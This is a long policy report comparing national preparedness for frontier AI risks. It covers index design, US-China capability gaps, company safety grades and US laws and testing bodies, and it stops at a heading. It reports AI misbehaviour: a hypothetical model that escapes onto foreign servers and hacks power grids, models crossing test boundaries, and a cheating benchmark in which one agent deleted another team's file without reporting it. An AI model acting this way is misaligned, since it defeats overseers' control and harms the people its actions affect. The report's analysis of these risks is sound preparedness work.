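# Comparing countries' preparedness for advanced AI risks

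## What it means for a country to be prepared for AI risk

Preparedness for AI risk is a country's ability to prevent, detect, respond to and recover from serious harm caused by artificial intelligence. Governments, research groups and international bodies compare countries' preparedness, and several publish rankings. Their results often differ, partly because they measure different things under similar names. Some count research papers and start-ups, some count laws, and some judge how well a civil service could use AI.

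The most serious of these harms come from frontier AI, meaning the most capable current general-purpose models and the agents built on them. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, from writing text to operating a computer. An agent plans and carries out a series of steps with little human supervision. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from a Beijing-based international organisation, defines the frontier by capability, with no threshold for size or computing power. A model may therefore stop counting as frontier AI within a year as more capable ones appear.

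### The harms a state might prepare for

Misuse is the most familiar danger. Models can find flaws in software and write code to exploit them, which helps attackers as well as defenders. They can also explain laboratory work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations. It records that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025, after tests had not ruled out that the models could help novices develop biological weapons.

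Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct it. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence ends in late 2025, judged that the systems of that time lacked the abilities to pose this risk, but that judgement is already dated. In August 2026 *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cited early signs that highly autonomous, goal-directed systems are "an imminent concern". By November the World Internet Conference was citing frontier models that had crossed the boundaries of their test environments and affected real systems.

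Critical systems can also fail without an attack or a loss of control over an AI model. Hospitals, banks and power companies increasingly use AI in their daily work, and many depend on the same few suppliers, so one outage could hit many banks at once. The World Internet Conference cites a finding by the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system, that a handful of firms provide most of the specialised chips, cloud services and pre-trained models behind generative AI.

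### Four tasks and one invented incident

Emergency planners usually divide their work into successive phases. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) lists four in China's Emergency Response Law: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) finds a similar sequence in plans for dealing with an AI that has escaped control: detection, verification, response and recovery. This sequence closely follows the cycle that the US standards agency NIST recommends for computer-security incidents. The labels differ slightly, but the tasks are prevention, detection, response and recovery.

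Suppose a company is testing an unreleased model. The model copies itself onto rented cloud servers in another country and starts breaking into the control systems of regional electricity firms from there. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) open *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* with a similar scenario, and argue that planners can work out what a government would need in such a crisis without knowing how likely it is.

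Preventive measures would have to be in place months before the escape. A law might have required the company to test for this ability and guard its servers, and a government laboratory might also have examined the model. What the laboratory tested for would depend largely on its mandate. South Korea's AI Safety Institute has loss of control in its mandate, while the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation focuses mainly on risks such as cyberattack and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026). If the story took place in the United States, the break-ins would fall within the centre's main work, but the escape that led to them might not.

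In an AI incident, the developer might see odd traffic leaving its network, the cloud company an unusual customer, and the electricity firms an intruder. Unless somebody has a duty to report, nobody may connect these signs for days. Someone must also verify what happened, because a criminal gang using a stolen model would look much the same from inside a power company but would call for a different response.

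Once officials know what they face, somebody has to take charge. The cyber agency, the energy regulator, the police and the AI laboratory could each claim the lead, and if the country hasn't chosen between them beforehand, it will have to do so during the attack. Whoever leads needs legal power to make a cloud company shut down servers and hand over records. In this case the servers are in another country, where an order from the victim's government may have no force. If the developer had released the system as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone could download its trained parameters and run it, there would be no complete list of copies to shut down. The Future Society's *AI Security Policy* notes that California, New York and the EU now require companies to report AI incidents, but points out that reporting an incident is not the same as responding to it.

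So the government has to call abroad, and it is not obvious whom to call. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, suggests that the UN's office for digital technology could develop protocols for cross-border AI incidents, which organisations could activate without waiting for states to agree on a treaty. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, an essay by an emergency humanitarian worker, raises related questions about who declares an international emergency, who speaks to the public when false messages are spreading, and who keeps governments in touch if normal lines fail.

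Recovery starts with restoring the electricity firms' systems from backups that the intruder could not reach. It also includes finding out what went wrong and changing the rules. Bengio and colleagues treat this last step as a separate part of resilience, which they define as a society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks.

Mengesha and colleagues distinguish capability from capacity, which matters for every comparison of countries. They use "capability" for something a government must be able to do, such as cutting a model off from its servers, and "capacity" for how much of that ability a particular government has. Statutes and published plans are easy to find and count, and they show that a government has recognised a task. It is much harder to learn from public documents whether its staff could carry out the task at short notice.

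### Adoption readiness, exposure and preparedness

Comparisons often confuse preparedness with adoption readiness and exposure. Adoption readiness is a country's ability to use AI productively in government and the economy. Exposure is how much harm a country could suffer because it builds, hosts or depends on AI systems.

Sources use "preparedness" and "readiness" inconsistently, so the term alone doesn't show which concept is meant. The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index largely covers how an economy would cope with change, while the World Internet Conference uses "governance readiness" for something close to preparedness as defined here.

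A country can stand high on one of the three and low on another:

- **High adoption readiness, weak preparedness.** The United States comes at or near the top of most rankings of AI readiness. Yet The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, found no federal plan for what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold.
- **High exposure, low adoption.** Bengio and colleagues estimate that fewer than one person in ten uses AI across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. An AI-assisted cyberattack or epidemic could reach those countries all the same. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, an analysis for the research organisation RAND, describes a future in which countries that gain little from AI still pay for accidents that others cause.
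- **High exposure, limited means to act.** When the American company Anthropic developed Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities, European networks were exposed to a system that no European authority had yet gained the power to inspect. Anthropic offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency. The EU's own right to demand access to such models was due to begin only in August 2026, as Agence Europe, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*, reported.

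*Are we ready for AI?* (Levy Yeyati, 2025), a comparison of seven indices, distinguishes two economic capacities: readiness, the capacity to adopt AI now, and preparedness, the capacity to adapt to the changes it brings. A country with fast networks and skilled officials but rigid labour markets and thin social protection might adopt AI well but adapt poorly. The reverse can also happen. The table compares examples of these two capacities with what the invented incident would require.

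| | Capacity to adopt | Capacity to adapt | Preparedness for severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Data, computing power, connectivity | Resilience and security | Backups out of an intruder's reach; means to isolate servers |
| People | AI skills, researchers | Retraining, help for displaced workers | Staff who can test models and trace an escaped one |
| Institutions | A national strategy, a data law | Agile regulation, enforcement | A lead agency with emergency powers |
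| International ties | Research collaboration | Shared standards, cross-border governance | Contacts for urgent warnings; joint exercises |

Neither of Levy Yeyati's capacities amounts to preparedness for a catastrophe. The capacity to adapt comes closer, since secure infrastructure and a regulator that enforces its rules would help the electricity firms. But much of it concerns jobs and skills, and a country could retrain every displaced worker without giving anyone the authority to switch off a server.

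Estonia's ranking depends heavily on what an index measures, even when catastrophic risk is left out. Its digital government puts it near the top of the Oxford Insights index, which concerns governments' ability to use AI, but it ranks only 32nd in Tortoise Media's index, which rewards start-ups, talent and commercial products. Estonia's integrated public services make it good at adopting AI, but they probably also raise its exposure, because a fault or an intruder can disrupt more services.

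### Safety institutes and composite indices

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. Its staff might try to make a model plan a cyberattack, measure how long it can work unaided, or look for ways around its safeguards. Some of these bodies don't have "safety" in their names, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They contribute mostly to prevention and detection, because running an emergency takes different powers and people from testing a model, and a government may give its institute no authority to order anything. If an index awards a point for having an institute, institutes with quite different remits will therefore get the same score.

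A composite index turns many separate measurements, called indicators, into one score. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a standard guide that the OECD wrote with the European Commission's research centre, sets out the steps. The compilers decide what they want to measure, choose indicators, fill gaps in the data, put everything on a common scale, and then weight and combine the results. A common way to rescale an indicator is

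rescaled value = (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

which gives the weakest country 0 and the strongest 1. The simplest score is then a weighted average of the rescaled values.

Averaging can hide a serious gap in a country's preparedness. Suppose an index has four equally weighted indicators, one for each task. Country A scores 1 on prevention, detection and recovery but 0 on response, for an average of 0.75. Country B scores 0.7 on everything, for an average of 0.70. Country A ranks higher, although nobody there could stop the escaped model. With a geometric mean, which multiplies the four values and takes the fourth root, Country A would fall to 0 and Country B would stay at 0.70. The data are the same in both cases, but the assumption about whether strength in one task can make up for weakness in another has changed. The OECD handbook warns that a composite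 "may disguise serious failings in some dimensions" if its construction is not transparent. It also acknowledges that the public finds a single score easier to interpret than a long list of indicators, which helps to explain why organisations keep producing composites.

### Why Europe is awkward to compare

"Europe" may mean the European Union, its member states or the whole continent, and which one is relevant depends on the task. The Union matters most for prevention. Its AI Act binds all member states, and the AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the rules for general-purpose models. The Office can evaluate a model, demand information and corrective measures from the provider, and apply sanctions. National authorities also have a large part in enforcement, since they check AI systems already on the market and can impose fines (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

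EU member states have the primary responsibility for managing cyber crises and control the police and the armed forces, while EU bodies share information and help to coordinate. If an escaped AI model attacked electricity firms in Estonia, the AI Office could question the developer, but the Estonian government would run the response.

The United Kingdom is outside the European Union and has its own laws and its own institute. The AI Act is not part of its domestic law. A single score for "Europe" would therefore combine at least two legal systems and more than two dozen sets of emergency powers.

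Scoring each country separately creates a different problem when countries share laws. The World Internet Conference assesses France, Germany, Italy and the UK but not the EU, and it names the EU's legal database as a source for many of its indicators. France, Germany and Italy can therefore each earn credit for the same EU law, even though an EU body, the AI Office, enforces part of it.

### The kinds of evidence

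Counts of models, chips and data centres show where advanced AI comes from, which is a large part of exposure, but they reveal little about what a government could do in a crisis. Laws, budgets and published plans are better evidence of who has which duties and powers, though plans may go unused and agencies may lack staff. Composite rankings combine such evidence into a single order, while other assessments report the results separately. For example, the World Internet Conference examined 24 countries and cautioned readers against treating the outcome as a ranking.

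Scenario studies start from an imagined crisis and work back to the powers and skills a government would need. They can expose gaps that a list of laws would not reveal, but their findings depend on which crisis is chosen. Mengesha and colleagues point out that pandemic influenza topped the British government's risk register from 2008 to 2020, yet planners failed to anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. Real events provide the most direct evidence, because they show whether officials noticed the problem, who took charge and what they managed to stop. However, an incident that a country handled well may have been much smaller than the one its planners fear.

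## Where advanced AI is built, and how safely its developers work

The United States and China build most of the world's leading AI models. American organisations released 50 notable models in 2025 and Chinese organisations released 30, twice as many as China released in 2024, according to The Next Web's (2026) report on Stanford University's annual AI Index. *What the 2026 AI Index Reveals About the Global AI Landscape* (Data Party THU) lists South Korea third with five, and Canada, France and the United Kingdom with one each. Private firms released 91.6% of that year's notable models, so governments mostly must deal with frontier AI through companies they do not own.

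### Money, computing capacity and people

Private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025, which The Next Web calculates as 23 times the $12.4 billion they put into China. More than three-quarters of the U.S. total went to California. The difference in total investment is probably smaller because, as CIW's *China closes the AI model gap* mentions, China also invests public money through state guidance funds.

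Governments elsewhere spend far less than private investors. The United States spent about $20.4 billion on AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. European governments committed about $3.7 billion in contracts over the same years, including $1.6 billion from Britain, $505 million from Germany and $320 million from France. The two totals are not strictly comparable because only the American one includes grants, and neither separates out spending on safety.

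Computing capacity is harder to compare. The Next Web reports that the United States has 5,427 data centres, but a small server hall and a campus used to train frontier models each add one to that total. An emergency planner would want to know how many AI chips each site holds, who owns them and who rents them.

The United States also has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, but Stanford HAI found that the number moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year alone. Switzerland and Singapore have the most per capita. These figures matter for preparedness because a government that wants to test models has to recruit from the same pool of people as the companies that build them.

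### How far behind China is

Estimates of the gap between the best American and Chinese models include a score difference of less than 3% and a lag of nine months. These conflict less than they might seem to, because the first compares scores on one day and the second compares the dates when models reached similar scores.

The lowest figure, 2.7%, comes from Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026). It was Anthropic's lead over the best Chinese model in March 2026 on Arena, a website where people see answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3%. Percentages like these are hard to interpret because Arena turns the votes into ratings that have no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, the odds of one model beating another would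 stay the same, but the percentage gap between them would shrink.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, into one index of capability. Every model at the frontier of this index since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

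Estimates of how many months Chinese models lag behind American ones depend on the method used, because companies release models at irregular intervals and two models rarely have the same score. Suppose the best American model scored 100 in January, a better one scored 110 in May, and a Chinese model reaches 105 in September. The lag is eight months if measured from the January model, which the Chinese model has overtaken, and four if measured from the May model, which it has not matched. A line fitted through the American scores would pass 105 in March, giving a lag of six months. The blogger scaling01 describes these three methods in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* and prefers the fitted line.

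The American government makes its own estimates. In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated up to then. It used nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and analysed the results with a method from educational testing. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The model's chance of solving the task is

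chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty will solve it half the time. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fitted all the results, weighting the five fields equally. It then put the abilities on a scale where an extra 200 points roughly triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 would have a more than 90% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek V4 had an even chance of solving. DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released some eight months earlier.

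DeepSeek's published results would put V4 level with American models that were only two months old. Much of the disagreement stems from which tests the evaluators chose. In three mathematics competitions V4 scored 96% or 97%, within three points of GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a software test that CAISI wrote and keeps private, it scored 44% against GPT-5.5's 78%. Companies can prepare their models for public tests, and the questions can leak into training data, so a private test is harder to game. *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, pointed out that DeepSeek was more modest in the text of its technical paper, where it placed V4 three to six months behind the frontier.

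CAISI is part of a government that is competing with China, which could bias its estimate. But it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and Epoch's average is only a month shorter. The best-supported estimate of the gap in spring 2026 is seven or eight months, and it covers only models that companies have released.

The lag may have grown since then. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that it could reach nine months, citing pressure from export controls and from a crackdown on distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Another reason, CFR suggests, is that American companies are using AI to speed up work on their next models.

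Other governments can use the lag to estimate roughly how much warning they will have. A dangerous ability that first appears in an American model is likely to appear in a Chinese one within a year, and perhaps much sooner.

### Who can inspect or stop a developer

A government has the most power over developers within its borders. It can demand their records, send inspectors and forbid a release. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Fable 5, an Anthropic model with safeguards on its hacking abilities, within days of its public release. The department cited national security, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The department later applied similar restrictions to OpenAI's Sol model.

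Other governments could have banned Fable 5 within their borders or hurried to repair the software flaws it might help people exploit, but they could not have ordered Anthropic to withdraw it everywhere. A jurisdiction with a market as large as the EU's can make safety testing a condition of sale, which gives it some influence over foreign developers. But a company can stay out of that market and keep building the model at home.

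A company's head office and its machines may also be in different countries. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026), a University of Cambridge study, therefore records the two separately. It divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements, including helium, chip design and data centre capacity. For 47 countries and territories, it lists which elements local firms supply and which ones firms of any nationality produce there. Swiss firms supply nine elements, but Switzerland hosts only one. Vietnamese firms supply just one, while Vietnam hosts four, including chip assembly and testing.

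Liu and Turobov caution that neither connection establishes government control. Suppose an American company runs a model in a data centre in the Gulf. The US government can give orders to the company's managers, and the host government can cut the power or send in the police. A European government whose hospitals use the model can do none of these things. If the model began attacking other systems, the host government might be able to stop it fastest, even if the host country had never trained a model.

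Outside the United States and China, which have a part in most or all stages of the chain, countries differ widely in what they could influence:

- **Europe.** Most European countries supply several elements, but within a few stages of the chain. France has a general-purpose developer in Mistral. Britain has Google DeepMind's headquarters in London, although the laboratory belongs to an American company.
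- **South Korea.** With five notable models in 2025, it has domestic developers that its government can inspect.
- **Japan.** Japanese firms take part in many stages of the chain with only a few elements in each. The country's AI policies give most attention to equipment.
- **The Gulf.** Many countries in the region have a place in only one or two stages. Qatar's policies emphasise data.

Governments do not always recognise the influence they have. Liu and Turobov examined 117 policy documents and found that about a third of references to the supply chain concerned four of its 137 elements: public subsidy, standards bodies, the rules for hosting data, and national or specialist datasets. The documents did not mention a third of the elements, so a country might make a component that every AI data centre needs and have no policy that mentions it.

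### How safely the companies work

How often a government would need these powers depends partly on companies' own precautions. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risks, graded nine developers in July 2026. Its staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June, and seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas. Not every expert graded every area, and each could decide how much weight to give the indicators. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each area, then averaged the six area grades.

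The table gives the overall results and the grades in two of the areas. Safety frameworks are companies' published rules for identifying and limiting severe risks. Existential safety covers preparation for extreme risks from systems that match or exceed human abilities.

| Company | Home country | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
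| Anthropic | United States | C+ | 2.66 | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | United States | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | United States (laboratory in London) | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | United States | D+ | 1.32 | C− | F |
| Z.ai | China | D− | 0.88 | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D− | 0.87 | D− | F |
| xAI | United States | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | France | F | 0.33 | F | F |

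Even the leaders did badly on the risks that matter most for preparedness. None of the nine developers had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model under review. Such a trial compares what people can do with and without a model's help, for instance in planning a biological attack. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral had published no safety framework.

The reviewers also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier pledges to pause development if their models approached dangerous limits. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have put a lasting alternative in place.

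The grades depend heavily on what companies disclose, and the institute acknowledges that it cannot verify their claims or easily tell poor transparency from poor practice. It sent all nine a questionnaire, and five replied. The four that did not, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, have the lowest scores. They may well be the least careful, but they also gave the graders the least information, and answering the questionnaire is itself one of the indicators.

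Chinese companies are harder to assess because China's system of regulation relies less on public documentation than America's or Europe's. To reduce this bias, the institute gave its reviewers a guide to Chinese rules, along with a summary of the new American state disclosure laws. The reviewers concluded that the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflected the rules they work under rather than their own safety leadership. CIW reports that China produced 812 papers on responsible AI in 2025, compared with 394 from the United States, but a count of papers reveals little about what companies do.

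### From companies to countries

Averaged by home country, the scores are 1.78 for the United States, 0.74 for China and 0.33 for France. The institute's grades are poor evidence about countries, although one country index includes them as a component. The gap between Anthropic and xAI, both American, is about twice the gap between the American and Chinese averages, and xAI scored lower than two of the three Chinese companies.

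The samples are very small. The institute chose companies with highly capable models and made sure to include at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia, but it did not choose them to represent countries. As a result, Mistral is the only company counted as European. If Google DeepMind were counted as British because its headquarters are in London, the United Kingdom would average 2.01 and overtake the United States, whose average would fall to 1.73.

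It is hard to judge European regulation by Mistral's last place. The EU has some of the most extensive AI law in the world, but the institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026, two months before the EU's powers to demand access to general-purpose models were due to begin. Company scores can also change quickly without any new law. Between the winter and summer editions of the index, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

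Tests of the models themselves avoid some of these problems because they do not depend on what a company chooses to publish. The security firm Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. It includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which the firm ran on 20 models in 25 scenarios. The test counts as cheating any tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that, when assigned to free space in a shared store of software files, deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

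| Model | Developer | Home country | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | United States | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | United States | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | United States | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | United States | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | United States | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | United States | 14.1% |
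| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | United States | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot among others | United States and China | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | United States | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | United States | 62.8% |

American models had both the best and worst results. Google DeepMind's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so even knowing which company made a model is a weak guide to its behavior. The sample includes few Chinese models. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, lists open-weight models from the Chinese developers Z.ai and Moonshot among the worst performers, along with one from the American chipmaker Nvidia.

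The estimates are rough because they rest on only 25 scenarios. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, and the top of that range nearly reaches Gemini 4 Neon's score. The ranking also depends on the hazard. Gray Swan separately tested resistance to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, and Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest on that test. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in good relations with some of the companies it ranks.

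### Models that leave their home country

A home government has less control over an open-weight model once the company releases it, because no order to the company can recall copies already downloaded. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. China's average lag is longer, at seven months, partly because that figure goes back to 2023.

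The gap in a dangerous skill such as hacking may be larger than this average. In July 2026, the British and American government institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, shortly before its developer, Moonshot AI, was due to publish the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two kinds of attack. In the first, the model had to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome. Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run any program on the target machine, which is the most serious outcome. The most capable models gained it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

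The second test was a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended business networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real attack would probably be harder.

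Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. To measure the American models' full abilities, the testers had to switch off safeguards that remain on in the public versions. A criminal with no special access may therefore find a weaker model that complies more useful than a stronger one that refuses. Governments would be unwise to treat the American lead as protection.

Open-weight models also create American dependence on China, the reverse of what most comparisons of AI power assume. Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy, according to a November 2026 report by US House committee chairmen (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Companies choose them because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as capable as the best closed models. The chairmen found that the United States has no open-weight alternative that competes on both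 price and performance. Williams (2026) similarly argues in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to cheaper open ones.

The chairmen, who are arguing for new policies, treat this as a security threat and a deliberate Chinese strategy. Their practical concern holds whatever China intends. The US government has authority over an American company that runs a Chinese model on its own servers, but not over the developer, who understands the model best. The chairmen warn that such models may differ in behaviour and security in ways that ordinary tests do not detect. If someone found a serious flaw, each user would have to repair or replace its own copy.

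Nobody has a full list of those users because much of the use is hard to track. The chairmen compare the situation with network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to pay to remove it. The chairmen recommend, among other things, finding out which AI models American organisations are running.

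## The United States: laws, institutions and emergency plans

The United States has no federal statute on the safety of frontier AI, though California and New York have passed such laws. The federal government relies mostly on voluntary agreements with companies. It also has strong general powers, such as export controls, that Congress granted for other purposes.

### What the states require

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework explaining how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks and protect unreleased models from theft. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.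 For example, a model might evade its developer's control or help someone make a biological weapon.

Companies must follow their own frameworks, and the state's attorney general can sue those that do not. These promises used to be voluntary, and companies still decide what to promise. A company can drop a pledge to pause development if it publishes the change, with its reasons, within 30 days. Companies do not need official approval to release a model.

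The computing threshold may also become outdated. Developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same computing power, so a dangerous model could fall below the threshold.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. The legislature's original bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments removed that ban, cut the fines and made most of the text similar to California's law.

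| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Main duty | Publish and follow a safety framework | Publish and follow a safety framework |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| State body | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
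| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

In December 2026, only the duties that California places on AI developers are in force. The state can enforce them against most of the American frontier industry because so many leading developers have their headquarters there.

### The federal attempt to displace state laws

Congress can override, or preempt, state laws by passing a federal law. In 2025 Republicans in the House of Representatives tried to bar states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1. In an executive order that December, President Donald Trump set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws his administration considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state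 law, so SB 53 stayed in force.

By June 2026 the administration had turned its attention to security. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted that Trump's executive order that month on early government access to frontier models included neither preemption nor a national reporting standard. Federal preemption would improve preparedness if Congress replaced the state duties with stronger national ones, but if Congress removed them without replacing them, the country would lose its main binding rules on frontier safety.

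### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The accord is voluntary and originally had no deadlines, but on 3 December the signatories agreed a timetable with federal officials.

By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and it will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore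 meet the December deadline before its auditor has examined anything.

The controls do address a serious danger. They should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A company that implemented them well would be less likely to let a model escape from a test, as happens in the invented incident with the electricity firms.

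The administration had not explained by early November how it would monitor the accord, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies for deceiving consumers and might treat a broken public commitment as deception, but lawsuits would be a slow way to enforce a safety control. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

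### Detecting a dangerous model

The main civilian testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the Commerce Department. It began under President Joe Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Such agreements are voluntary, and CAISI has no legal power to demand a model or forbid its release.

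The US federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* gave CAISI a leading part in evaluating frontier models for national-security risks. It also assigned CAISI to assess foreign models, which led to tests of models such as DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3. These tests require real expertise, but CAISI is very small for the job. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In 2025, American private investors put roughly 28,600 times CAISI's annual budget into AI.

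CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the administration removed Collin Burns within a week of the appointment. Officials forced Burns out for having worked at Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute, according to a Washington Post account cited in the Ukrainian news report *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026). The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The head of the parent institute has since also served as acting director.

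By August members of Congress were asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its evaluations. In the autumn the administration renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described a plan for three of the centre's senior officials to report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Some observers think this could bring the centre more influence and money. Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress its findings to please the industry. In a crisis, closer access to the president could speed up a decision, but the public and other governments might have less reason to trust a warning from testers who work for politicians.

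CAISI's budget understates federal testing capacity because the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government systems, also has a large role. The June executive order set up a sequence of steps:

1. The NSA runs a classified set of tests to measure what frontier models can do.
2. Its director consults other officials and designates the most capable as "covered frontier models".
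3. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to a group of trusted partners.

Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts these classified tests with the EU's public criteria for classifying AI systems. Secrecy makes the tests harder to game and keeps hacking methods from attackers, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the NSA tests for loss of control or sets sensible thresholds.

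The administration finished the detailed framework for this testing in August. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The number of companies taking part is also unclear. In *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported that the NSA's deputy director would not name the participants.

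### Evaluators inside the companies

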